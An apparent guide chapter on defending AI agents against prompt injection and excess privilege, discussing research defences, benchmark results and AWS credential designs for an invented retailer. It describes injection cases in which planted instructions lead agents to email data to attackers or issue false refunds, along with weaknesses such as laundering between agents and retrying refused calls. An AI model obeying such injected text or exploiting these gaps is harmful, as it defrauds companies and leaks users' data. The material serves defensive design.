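Researchers commonly test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and, in its original version, 629 security tests. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places hostile instructions where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. A program then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether, for example, money moved. The two main results are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent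 completes. Both are needed because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack but do no useful work.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks and keeps task performance comparable. Newer results also show strong protection, but with greater drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of specialised agents. In each team, an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. The researchers ran 949 attack cases per model in three configurations. One of these, multi-CaMeL, is their extension of CaMeL that also controls what agents send each other.

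| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

They measured the loss in performance partly on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

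With CaMeL, a company that uses one of the strongest models would give up about 14 points of task success to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. Losing one task in seven seems excessive to protect an internal summary, but it may be reasonable for payments. The measured attack rate may also understate the risk, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers broke defences that had looked nearly perfect against fixed ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so a cleverer injection shouldn't weaken it.

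### When one agent instructs another

In all the attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents, one agent passed on untrusted text and the next treated it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrate it with three agents that each run CaMeL. An orchestrator delegates to one agent that queries a database and another that sends notifications. The user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contains an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

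The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handle the database contents as data, and neither changes its program. The orchestrator then inserts the summary, which still contains the attacker's instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole message as a request from its user and writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

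Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem affects any system with at least two agents if one of them can read untrusted text and users can ask any agent to feed one tool's result into its next tool call. If the reading agent has a sub-agent, some request will make it pass the text down. If it has only a parent, it can return the text, and some request will make the parent call it again with that text in the new instruction. In both cases, an agent plans from untrusted text.

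Multi-CaMeL closes this route by splitting every message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and named values, which that model can use but not see. The interpreter rejects a call if anything in the instructions came from a tool. The orchestrator in the example would have to write "send the provided content to the recipient" and attach the summary separately.

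The proof that this works covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent and messages travel only between parent and child. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared databases and message queues to future work. The invented retailer's agents communicate through a shared system of this kind, because Mail writes a label in the ticket system, which then starts Refund. The proof therefore doesn't cover the retailer, although the same precaution still makes sense there.

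### Permissions that shrink as the agent reads

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, let untrusted text influence an agent's plans and then reduce what the agent may do. Software outside the model records every principal whose information has influenced an action. It permits the action only if the company's existing access rules would let every one of those principals perform it. For a set X of such principals,

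allowed(X) = the intersection of permissions(u) over every u in X

A role's permissions stay the same whatever the agent reads. Under Conflux, each new author can shrink the allowed set but never expand it.

In one of their examples, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben may update that record. If Ben has hidden an instruction in the report, the agent might follow it, but it can't do anything that Ben isn't allowed to do. The system never has to decide whether the report contained an attack. Ben could still cause a harmful action if he and Ava both have permission for it. The basic rule also covers only the kind of action, not its details, so a permitted payment could still be for the wrong amount.

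The order of work matters under this rule, because an agent that reads Ben's report before finishing Ava's task may lose a permission it needs for that task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order with this in mind, or having a separate agent read the report.

The paper proves that the rule prevents such escalation if the record of influences is complete, but this condition is hard to meet. In one example, an attacker who controls a message gateway lets a colleague's harmless message through and holds back another message that contradicts it. The record names the colleague as the author and omits the attacker, even though the attacker has changed what the agent does.

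Imprecise records also block legitimate work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested the rule on 351 symbolic cases without a language model. In 208 of them, the agent could have completed the task securely. When the software counted everyone who might have written a piece of data, it wrongly refused 35 of those 208, or about 17%. When it counted only the actual authors, it refused none. These figures describe the rule, not a working agent. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so they can't show how well Conflux prevents harmful actions or how many tasks it stops the agent from completing.

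At the invented retailer, the rule would be too strict. A customer's email leads to the label that starts Refund, so the customer has influenced the payment. Because customers aren't allowed to create refunds, Conflux would block every refund a customer asked for, honest or not. The retailer needs a way to specify that a check against its own records can justify the payment despite the customer's influence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave the question of when a check may remove someone from the list to future work.

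### A vendor's account

In *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, identity software company ConductorOne says it uses a version of the dual-model pattern in its agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to systems. ConductorOne sells this product and publishes no measurements, so its account is useful as a description of the design but not as evidence that it works.

ConductorOne treats the reason an employee gives for each request as untrusted. A quarantined agent reads the reason and usually converts it into one of several fixed options. If an employee writes that a request is critical and demands immediate approval, the privileged agent is told only that the employee considers it urgent. The privileged agent can then approve, deny or reassign the request, using only a short, fixed list of tools. ConductorOne uses many quarantined agents, each for one kind of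 input, and gives every privileged agent an identity that administrators can review and revoke.

In ConductorOne's design, the quarantined agent's output goes to the agent that grants access, so an attacker who controls that output can choose the most favourable of the fixed options. The company's claim that a fully compromised quarantined agent has nowhere to go is therefore true only of its tools. The fixed options are still safer than the written summary that the company allows when they aren't enough. ConductorOne describes the summary as a cleaned-up reduction of the original, but a model that has read a hostile text writes it, so an instruction could survive in it.

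### Mail and Refund, redesigned

At the invented retailer, Mail's model currently reads each email and calls the labelling tool itself. The retailer takes that tool away. Mail's role keeps `tickets:label`, but only the ordinary software around the model uses it. Mail may pass on a ticket number and one of five labels: "refund due", "delivery", "faulty item", "question" or "other". A request now goes through these steps:

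1. The software opens a new session with one email and no tools, so an email can't affect how Mail labels the next one.
2. The model outputs a label. If the output is anything other than one of the five, the ticket goes to an employee.
3. The software applies the label to the ticket that the email belongs to. It already has the ticket number, so the model never chooses one.
4. If the label is "refund due", the ticket system looks up the order in the customer's account and starts Refund with that order number. It doesn't copy a number from the email, because the customer could have typed someone else's.
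5. Refund checks the order record, and `create-refund` checks it again before paying.

An attacker can no longer relabel other people's tickets or send free text to Refund. They can still get their own ticket labelled "refund due" through an injection or a convincing lie about a parcel, so the retailer still needs its earlier rule that a label may open a refund case but never settle one.

Without that rule, Mail could in effect issue refunds that its own role doesn't allow. When one agent acts on another's unverified output, their two narrow roles can work as one broad role. To work out what an attacker could do through Mail, a designer has to count both Mail's own permissions and everything other agents will do because of its output.

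The check in step 5 is only as reliable as the record it uses. If warehouse staff set the return status when they scan a parcel, a customer can't easily fake it. If customers can set it themselves by clicking "I have sent this back" on the website, an attacker controls both the label and the evidence for it. An attacker can also open many refund cases to waste the retailer's time, so the ticket system should allow only one open case per order.

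### What separation costs

A divided system has more parts to build and maintain. An email system needs a list of labels, software to enforce it and a queue for emails that don't fit. CaMeL also requires developers to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any. Committing to a program early also contributed to most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined, because the data turned out to require a different approach. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the parent agent's program continued without checking for the change.

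The hardest tasks to divide are those whose next step legitimately depends on the untrusted text. Examples include Christodorescu and colleagues' agent that discovers a second, related GitLab issue, and Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent. AgentDojo may understate this difficulty. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions step by step, describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks, plans that change along the way and helpful outside instructions. A design that ignores all outside instructions will probably do worse on that benchmark. For such tasks, a company can keep a more flexible agent and have a rule engine or a person check its individual calls.

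The retailer will have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer writes that one of two shirts arrived torn and that a refund of half the money would be fine. Mail can pass on "refund due" or "faulty item", but not that one shirt was torn or that the customer would accept half. Refund finds no return on record for the order and declines to pay, so an employee has to read the email. The retailer could add a label for partial refunds or a field for the amount, but the customer would then control that value too, and Refund would need another record to check it against.

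## Narrow permissions for each task and require approval where needed

A role that covers all of an agent's tasks is too broad for any one of them. Refund, for example, can read every order, although each case concerns only one. The excess is often large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to a code project).

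The retailer can remove part of this excess by issuing narrower credentials before a task starts, and more of it by checking every tool call during the task. Some permitted calls will still be risky, and those need a person's approval or a cap on the possible loss.

### Credentials for a single order

AgentCore's settings can't narrow an execution role from one run to the next. AWS therefore suggests limiting that role to basic permissions, such as writing logs. To access company data, the software would separately request temporary credentials under a role that has the data permissions, and attach a session policy to narrow those permissions.

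At the invented retailer, a refund case could run like this:

1. The ticket system opens a case for order 48213 and starts a small program, the dispatcher.
2. The dispatcher puts the order number into a fixed template for a session policy.
3. It sends the policy to AWS with a request for 15-minute credentials under Refund's data role.
4. It starts a new Refund session with those credentials. Only now does the model read anything.

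The finished session policy looks like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadThisOrder",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:123456789012:table/refund-orders",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAllValues:StringEquals": { "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["48213"] }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CreateRefund",
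      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-central-1:123456789012:function:create-refund"
    }
  ]
}
```

The condition in the first statement limits reads to records whose key is 48213, so the order number has to be the table's main key. A request has to satisfy both the session policy and the role's policy, so the session policy doesn't repeat the role's network condition.

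Trusted code must choose the session policy. If the model filled in the order number, an injected instruction could make it use a different one. Where that code runs also matters. In AWS's example, the agent's own software requests the credentials, so an attacker who took over that software could request them again without a session policy and get everything the data role allows. The retailer avoids this by running the dispatcher separately and naming only the dispatcher in the data role's trust policy.

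The second statement is weaker than the first because AWS checks which function Refund calls but not the order number it passes. An attacker with these credentials could therefore request a refund on someone else's order. To limit this, `create-refund` should pay only for orders that have an open refund case. An attacker could still get refunds paid on other open cases, but not on orders without one.

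The shortest credential lifetime AWS allows is fifteen minutes, so if a refund case takes one minute, the credentials keep working for another fourteen. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime, and a system can do the first without the second. Here the leftover access covers only one order, so it does little harm.

This method requires control over the software that requests the credentials, so a developer who uses a ready-made coding assistant with ready-made tool servers can't insert session policies into its calls. In that case, AWS advises choosing a narrow role for the assistant in advance and limiting it with a permissions boundary.

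### Engines that check each tool call

Cloud credentials can't restrict the recipient of an email or the amount of a refund, and agent frameworks often don't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks and found that they control which tools a model gets but, by default, don't authorise each call.

A policy engine is a program between the agent and its tools that receives every proposed call, with its arguments, and allows or refuses it. Policy engines differ mainly in where their rules come from.

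In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the permissions for each task. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model first writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

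Progent compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. It applies a narrower policy at once but requires approval for a broader one. Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction tricks the model into proposing a policy that allows the `send_email` tool, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

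MiniScope instead computes its rules from OAuth scopes, the published, named permissions that services such as Google offer when a user connects an outside program. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* explains that MiniScope works out which scopes contain which others, assigns weights, and solves an optimisation problem to pick the lowest-weight set that covers the task. Many tasks have more than one minimal set of scopes, so whoever sets the weights in effect decides which excess permissions the agent gets.

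*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. An administrator sets rules that agents and their users can't change, and each agent, tool and database has fixed labels. SEAgent records how information flows between them and compares the path with the rules, which can allow a call, block it or ask the user. It can follow a path through several agents, so it can catch one agent misusing another as a confused deputy. If the retailer required a person's approval for any payment that a customer's email has influenced, every refund case would stop for approval.

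MetaPermit divides the work between a model and fixed rules. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five multiple-choice questions about each call:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

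The engine then decides by applying the designer's prewritten rules to these answers. In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob 1,500 dollars, but a note in her transaction list contains an instruction to pay Eve. The tool serves Alice's goal, but her request doesn't justify Eve as the recipient, so the engine refuses the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then pay Bob. Planted text can't affect the first two answers because they depend only on the user's request.

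The published results look strong:

| Engine and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| SEAgent, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | Varies | 0% | About the same, on other benchmarks |
| MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B model | 26.49% | 0.00% | Fell from 62.37% to 50.13% |
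| MetaPermit, MiniMax-M2.7 model | 2.85% | 0.08% | Fell from 62.77% to 53.92% |

In Progent's main tests, the approver accepted every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The improvement came from the policies the model wrote. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of the policy updates there were expansions, so the reviewer had little work.

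Ji and colleagues used one pair of benchmarks to measure SEAgent's protection against attacks and another pair to measure its effect on ordinary work, so a rule set strict enough to stop the attacks may differ from the one that left ordinary work unharmed. They also assume that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them, so they do not account for the hallucinations and logic errors that AWS warns about.

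MetaPermit reduced task completion mostly on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark, in which outside instructions are sometimes useful. With the Qwen model, completion fell from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks, from 61% to 15% on everyday tasks and from 69% to 19% on GitHub tasks. On the older AgentDojo tasks, MetaPermit did little harm overall. An agent that has to act on instructions in outside text would fail most of its tasks under these rules.

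The same call can also get different decisions. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, and only 42% of the calls got the same decision every time, compared with 32% when a model decided directly. An agent might therefore get a refused call approved by repeating it.

### The privilege that the engines leave open

An attack succeeds in these tests only if the model follows the injected instructions and the engine then allows the call. A low success rate may mean the model never proposed the harmful call, in which case the test doesn't show whether the engine would have stopped it.

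Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, put the question to the engines directly. They took the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and generated 10,471 tests, each of which offers an engine one call at a certain point in a task. Some calls are necessary for the task. Others use the wrong tool, the wrong file or the wrong amount, or are the calls an attacker in the benchmark would want. Each unnecessary call has a weight w: 1 for a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. The main score is

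leakage = (sum of w over the unnecessary calls the engine allows) / (sum of w over all unnecessary calls)

An engine that refused every call would get the best possible score, zero, so they also report the share of necessary calls that an engine allows. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model behind each defence. The last two rows are reference points, the first of which checks only tool names.

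| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Attacks it would permit | Task completion, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
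| Tool names only | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| Exact arguments, from the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not measured |

Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would permit a call. AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once per task. In the Auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow a call.

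The results support Progent's claim that it doesn't hurt ordinary work, at least with this model, but they give less support to its security figures. Progent would permit every call needed for 34 of the 609 attacks (5.6%), and only the agent's own resistance would stop those. In one task, a user asks to change a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that amount, but it also allowed 0.01. The 5.6% figure falls to 3.4% if each call is counted at every point in the task where it could occur, because Progent narrows its policy as the work proceeds.

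The test can't rank the four middling defences because their margins of error overlap. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on how Sharma and colleagues built the calls. They didn't test SEAgent, MetaPermit or MiniScope, so the zeros for SEAgent and MetaPermit haven't been checked this way. In the most similar experiment, Ma and colleagues gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls together with text written to manipulate its answers, and it refused them all.

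The last row of the table, exact rules on arguments, is the useful one for the retailer. Such rules leave almost nothing open, but somebody has to know the right arguments in advance. Nobody does for a general assistant, which is why these engines use a model. Refund is predictable enough that the retailer doesn't need a model-based engine. The case supplies the order number and the order record supplies the amount, so ordinary code in `create-refund` can check both.

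### Extra access for a limited time

A company can use just-in-time access for permissions that an agent rarely needs. Microsoft stresses that the access must end automatically, because temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. The MCP specification recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary.

This shifts the problem to the requests. Someone has to grant each one, and an injected agent can ask as easily as an honest one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, tries to make most of these decisions automatic by charging for access. An agent has a free baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit, and within it the agent can borrow more for a limited time, such as 60 minutes for reading or 20 for writing. The charge comes out of a budget that refills slowly:

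cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w), summed over the extra permissions the agent holds

Here w measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session has acquired one of the Rule of Two's properties and 3 if it has acquired two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. A session keeps a property even after the permission that added it has ended, because the model may still have the data in its context.

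For example, a coding agent that has read public issues, which are untrusted input, uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute while it has permission to read the project's code. Adding write permission lets it change public state, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes and then borrows write access for six more, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

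In the paper's attack example, an issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, one a minute, until its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the system withdraws access to all eight. The ban on the third property, not the budget, prevents the theft by stopping the agent from publishing anything.

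The budget sets a firm bound on the total power of the extra permissions, summed over every minute the agent holds them. That total can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any credit the owner approves. With the example's 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the bound over an hour is 900, enough to hold at most 15 read permissions for the whole hour. But an agent can copy a repository in seconds, so limiting time does little to prevent disclosure. The paper acknowledges this, and recommends a ban or approval for each use where misuse can't be undone. The bound also fails if the agent can reach a credential that the system didn't issue.

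These examples come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. The paper lists seven open questions:

- whether agents respond to the prices;
- how to set them;
- how to label tools correctly;
- whether someone can build and verify the system that issues the credentials;
- how owners should handle requests that exceed the budget;
- how attackers could exploit the scheme;
- how to share a budget among several agents.

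Parkinson and colleagues partly answered the first question with their tests of privilege labels. They didn't enforce a budget in any test, so nobody yet knows how much the prices would add to a hard limit.

### When a person should approve

Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. Microsoft's examples are deleting data, exporting it and changing privileges. Refunds are also hard to undo, but the retailer would gain little from the agent if an employee had to approve each one. The retailer can instead require approval only for exceptions, such as a claim with no return on record.

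The approver needs facts that the agent didn't write. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation from trusted records of the task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the session has touched, because an injected instruction may control the agent's own account. For a refund, the employee should see:

- the order number, the price paid and the amount of the proposed refund
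- the return status, and whether the warehouse or the customer set it
- earlier refunds to the same customer
- the rule that sent the case for approval.

The employee may also need the customer's email, but the screen should present it as the customer's claim. Showing no summary would be better than showing one from Mail's model that reads "return confirmed, please pay urgently".

It helps to combine related requests. In the coding example, one request for access to 22 private repositories during a task to summarise issues immediately looks wrong to the owner, while 22 separate prompts might each look routine. The approval must also apply to the exact call. If an employee approves 40 euros for order 48213, `create-refund` should reject any other amount or order. It should look up the decision in the approval system and never rely on the agent's claim that somebody approved.

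It is harder to establish how often people approve without reading. The same paper reports that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Careless users could produce that rate, but so could careful users if 93% of the prompts were reasonable. Telling the two apart would require separate approval rates for good and bad requests. Careless approval is still a concern because, if one prompt in a thousand is hostile, an employee who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets little reminder to read the next one.

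Progent's 0% with manual review shows what an attentive reviewer can do in an experiment, but a busy support desk may not match it. The retailer can measure its own rate by occasionally adding false claims to the queue, with payment disabled, and recording how often employees approve them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging controls by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. If employees approve most of the planted claims, more approval prompts will probably make things worse.

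A company can instead let a model decide, as Auto mode does. In Ajar's tests, Auto mode reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points, but it left far more privilege open than the other defences did.

### Limits on amount and rate

A cap works even when the model, the policy engine and the approver all make the wrong decision. Refund can pay at most 200 euros at a time. Suppose an attacker gets it to pay 30 false claims an hour, and the retailer takes two hours to notice:

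200 euros × 30 refunds an hour × 2 hours = 12,000 euros

If `create-refund` also stops after 20 refunds a day, the most the attacker can get is

200 euros × 20 refunds = 4,000 euros

The attacker reaches that daily cap after 40 minutes, and the retailer loses nothing more until the next day, however slowly it reacts. The longer the attack goes unnoticed, the more the cap saves. Over two days, the retailer could lose up to 288,000 euros without the cap and up to 8,000 with it.

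Details of the count can weaken the cap:

- **Midnight.** If the count resets at midnight, an attack from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. can use two days' allowance and take 8,000 euros. Counting the refunds in the previous 24 hours prevents this.
- **Copies.** If five copies of Refund each kept their own count, they could pay 100 refunds a day between them, or 20,000 euros. `create-refund` should keep one count for all of them.
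- **Simultaneous calls.** Two calls could both find 19 refunds on record and both pay. The function has to check the count and add to it in a single step.

The cap should leave room for ordinary variation. If customers are owed an average of 12 refunds a day and the claims arrive independently, they will be owed more than 20 on about four days a year. Real claims come in bunches, such as after Christmas, so the retailer should check its records before setting the cap. Claims above the cap can go to an employee.

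An attacker can also use up the cap on purpose, making honest customers wait. The elastic proposal has the same weakness, since an injected agent can use up the budget that legitimate work needs. A smaller cap per customer can reduce the problem, but an attacker with many accounts could get around it. A day of slow refunds still costs the retailer less than a day of unlimited false ones, and support staff can see from an unexpected queue of claims that something is wrong.

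## Let an agent act for a user without giving it the user's account

So far each agent has worked for the whole company, with the same permissions whoever its work concerned. Suppose the invented retailer now lets employees ask the Report agent questions about sales. A clerk in the Lyon store is allowed to see only that store's figures, while the finance director is allowed to see those for all 40 stores, so Report has to give them different answers to the same question.

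The retailer could have Report sign in as the employee who is asking, or use its own role for everyone. Or Report could present a token that names both itself and the employee, so the sales system can check both.

### Signing in as the user

If Report took on the clerk's role to run her sales query, it could also look up orders, read customer tickets and open her payslips. Hostile instructions in a product title could then lead it to read customers' orders, which its own role doesn't allow.

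AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists giving an agent the user's account among common mistakes, because the agent then has all the user's permissions for the whole session and, as with any reuse of an employee's role, investigators can't tell the agent's actions from the user's in the logs. If a retailer's agent uses a clerk's account, the retailer might have to lock the clerk out too in order to stop the agent.

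Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, goes further in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He thinks an agent deserves less trust than the person using it, even for data that person is allowed to see. An agent can finish a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, such as calling an interface the employee never meant to use. Immuta has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point holds for any employee whose account allows much more than she normally does with it.

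### One role for everyone

If Report uses only its own role, that role has to cover all 40 stores so that Report can answer the finance director. The clerk can then ask which stores had the worst month and get an answer she couldn't have looked up herself. The sales system allows the request because it comes from Report, which may read every store's figures. The clerk gets the data through a confused deputy, much as Hardy's user did, but by asking an ordinary question.

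The Hacker News published an example of this in an article contributed by Wing Security, which sells monitoring for such agents. A marketing company with about 1,000 employees gives a shared agent broad access to its customer data. A new hire with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent why customers are leaving, and it returns sensitive details about specific customers. The log lists the request under the agent's name, not the new hire's. The company is unnamed, so the case is best read as an illustration. Wing Security claims that nobody misconfigured anything, but that seems generous, since somebody gave the agent access to those records and let the whole team question it.

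A filter that the agent's code adds to each query, such as "only the Lyon store", is a single point of failure, according to AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The agent's credentials still give access to the full dataset, so a bug in the filter or a successful injection exposes all of it. An instruction in the prompt to respect each employee's rank would be even weaker.

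When an agent isn't working for a particular user, its own role is the right choice. Report's weekly summary runs on a schedule and covers the whole company, so no employee's permissions should limit it. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* documents a separate AgentCore call for this case, which returns a token that contains no user identity.

### A token that names both

An on-behalf-of token is a signed credential that names both the agent and the user it acts for. Most systems that issue them build on OAuth, a family of standards that let a program use part of a user's account without the password. The relevant standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program exchange one token for another meant for a particular target.

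Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* explains what such a request can contain. A subject token represents the user and an actor token represents the agent. The request can also state the target service and the permissions wanted there. For the clerk's question, the main contents of the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-117",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
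  "aud": "sales-service",
  "scope": "sales:read"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement the issuer vouches for. `sub` is the user, `act` is the party acting for her, and `aud` (for "audience") is the only service that should accept the token. A real token also has an issuer, an expiry time and a signature. The signature keeps the clerk and the model from altering the token unnoticed.

Without the `act` claim, the token might represent the clerk alone. Cerbos' *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost* describes this as the difference between impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a user has all the user's rights, and nobody downstream can tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the record shows that it acted for the user. Cerbos adds that most naive implementations use impersonation because it is less work.

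On AgentCore, the clerk's question would travel like this:

1. The clerk signs in through the retailer's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. It returns a signed token.
2. The chat application sends her question and the token to AgentCore.
3. AgentCore checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time. The retailer can also require a particular claim, such as a department. If a check fails, AgentCore rejects the request before any of the agent's code runs.
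4. AgentCore calls `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT`, which takes the agent's name and the clerk's token, and gets back a workload access token that binds the two identities together.
5. The workload access token works only inside AgentCore. Report's software therefore presents it to AgentCore's identity service and asks for access to the sales service. The identity service exchanges the clerk's identity for a token that the sales service accepts.
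6. The sales service checks that token and allows or refuses the request.

Step 5 is the OAuth exchange. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced the feature's general release in April. It describes the new token as narrower than the old one, specific to one target and carrying both identities. The agent can't request a token for the finance director while it is answering the clerk, because the workload access token ties the request to the clerk.

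AgentCore also has an easier method, in which the calling application can put a user ID in a request header and AgentCore accepts it without checking it against a login. If the retailer's chat application copied that ID from something the clerk's browser sent, she could type in the finance director's ID. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* recommends the signed token for production wherever the company has an identity provider. It also gives a policy that denies the header method, and the retailer should apply that policy to Report.

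### What the clerk gets from Report

When the target checks both identities, an action goes ahead only if both may perform it:

allowed = permissions(Report) ∩ permissions(clerk)

In the invented example, that works out as follows:

| Request | Report may | Clerk may | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Lyon store's sales | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the Nice store's sales | Yes | No | Refused |
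| Look up a customer's order | No | Yes | Refused |
| Post in the internal channel | Yes | No | Refused |

A shared role would allow the second and fourth requests, and borrowed credentials would allow the third.

AWS shows how to enforce much of this for a DynamoDB table, in an example where Sales and Finance staff share one agent. Adapted to the retailer, the identity provider adds the clerk's store to her signed ID token. Report's software presents that token to AWS and receives credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the store as a tag. The role behind those credentials has this policy:

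```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOwnStore",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:Query"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:123456789012:table/store-sales",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
          "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/store}"]
        }
      }
    }
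  ]
}
```

The actions and the table come from Report's permissions, and the condition comes from the clerk's, so the role allows only what both permit. If the model requests the Nice figures, AWS refuses. A prompt can't change the tag, because the tag comes from the signed token. Employees who may see every store need a second role without the condition, with a trust policy that admits only them.

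The arrangement fails if Report has another way to reach the same table. In AWS's example, the agent's execution role has no access to DynamoDB. But the weekly summary needs every store's figures, so if one deployment of Report did both jobs, it could use the summary's credentials to answer the clerk. The retailer should run the two jobs separately, under different roles. It should also store each user's answers separately. Otherwise, Report could save the finance director's answer in shared memory and retrieve it for the clerk without sending the sales system a new request that it could refuse.

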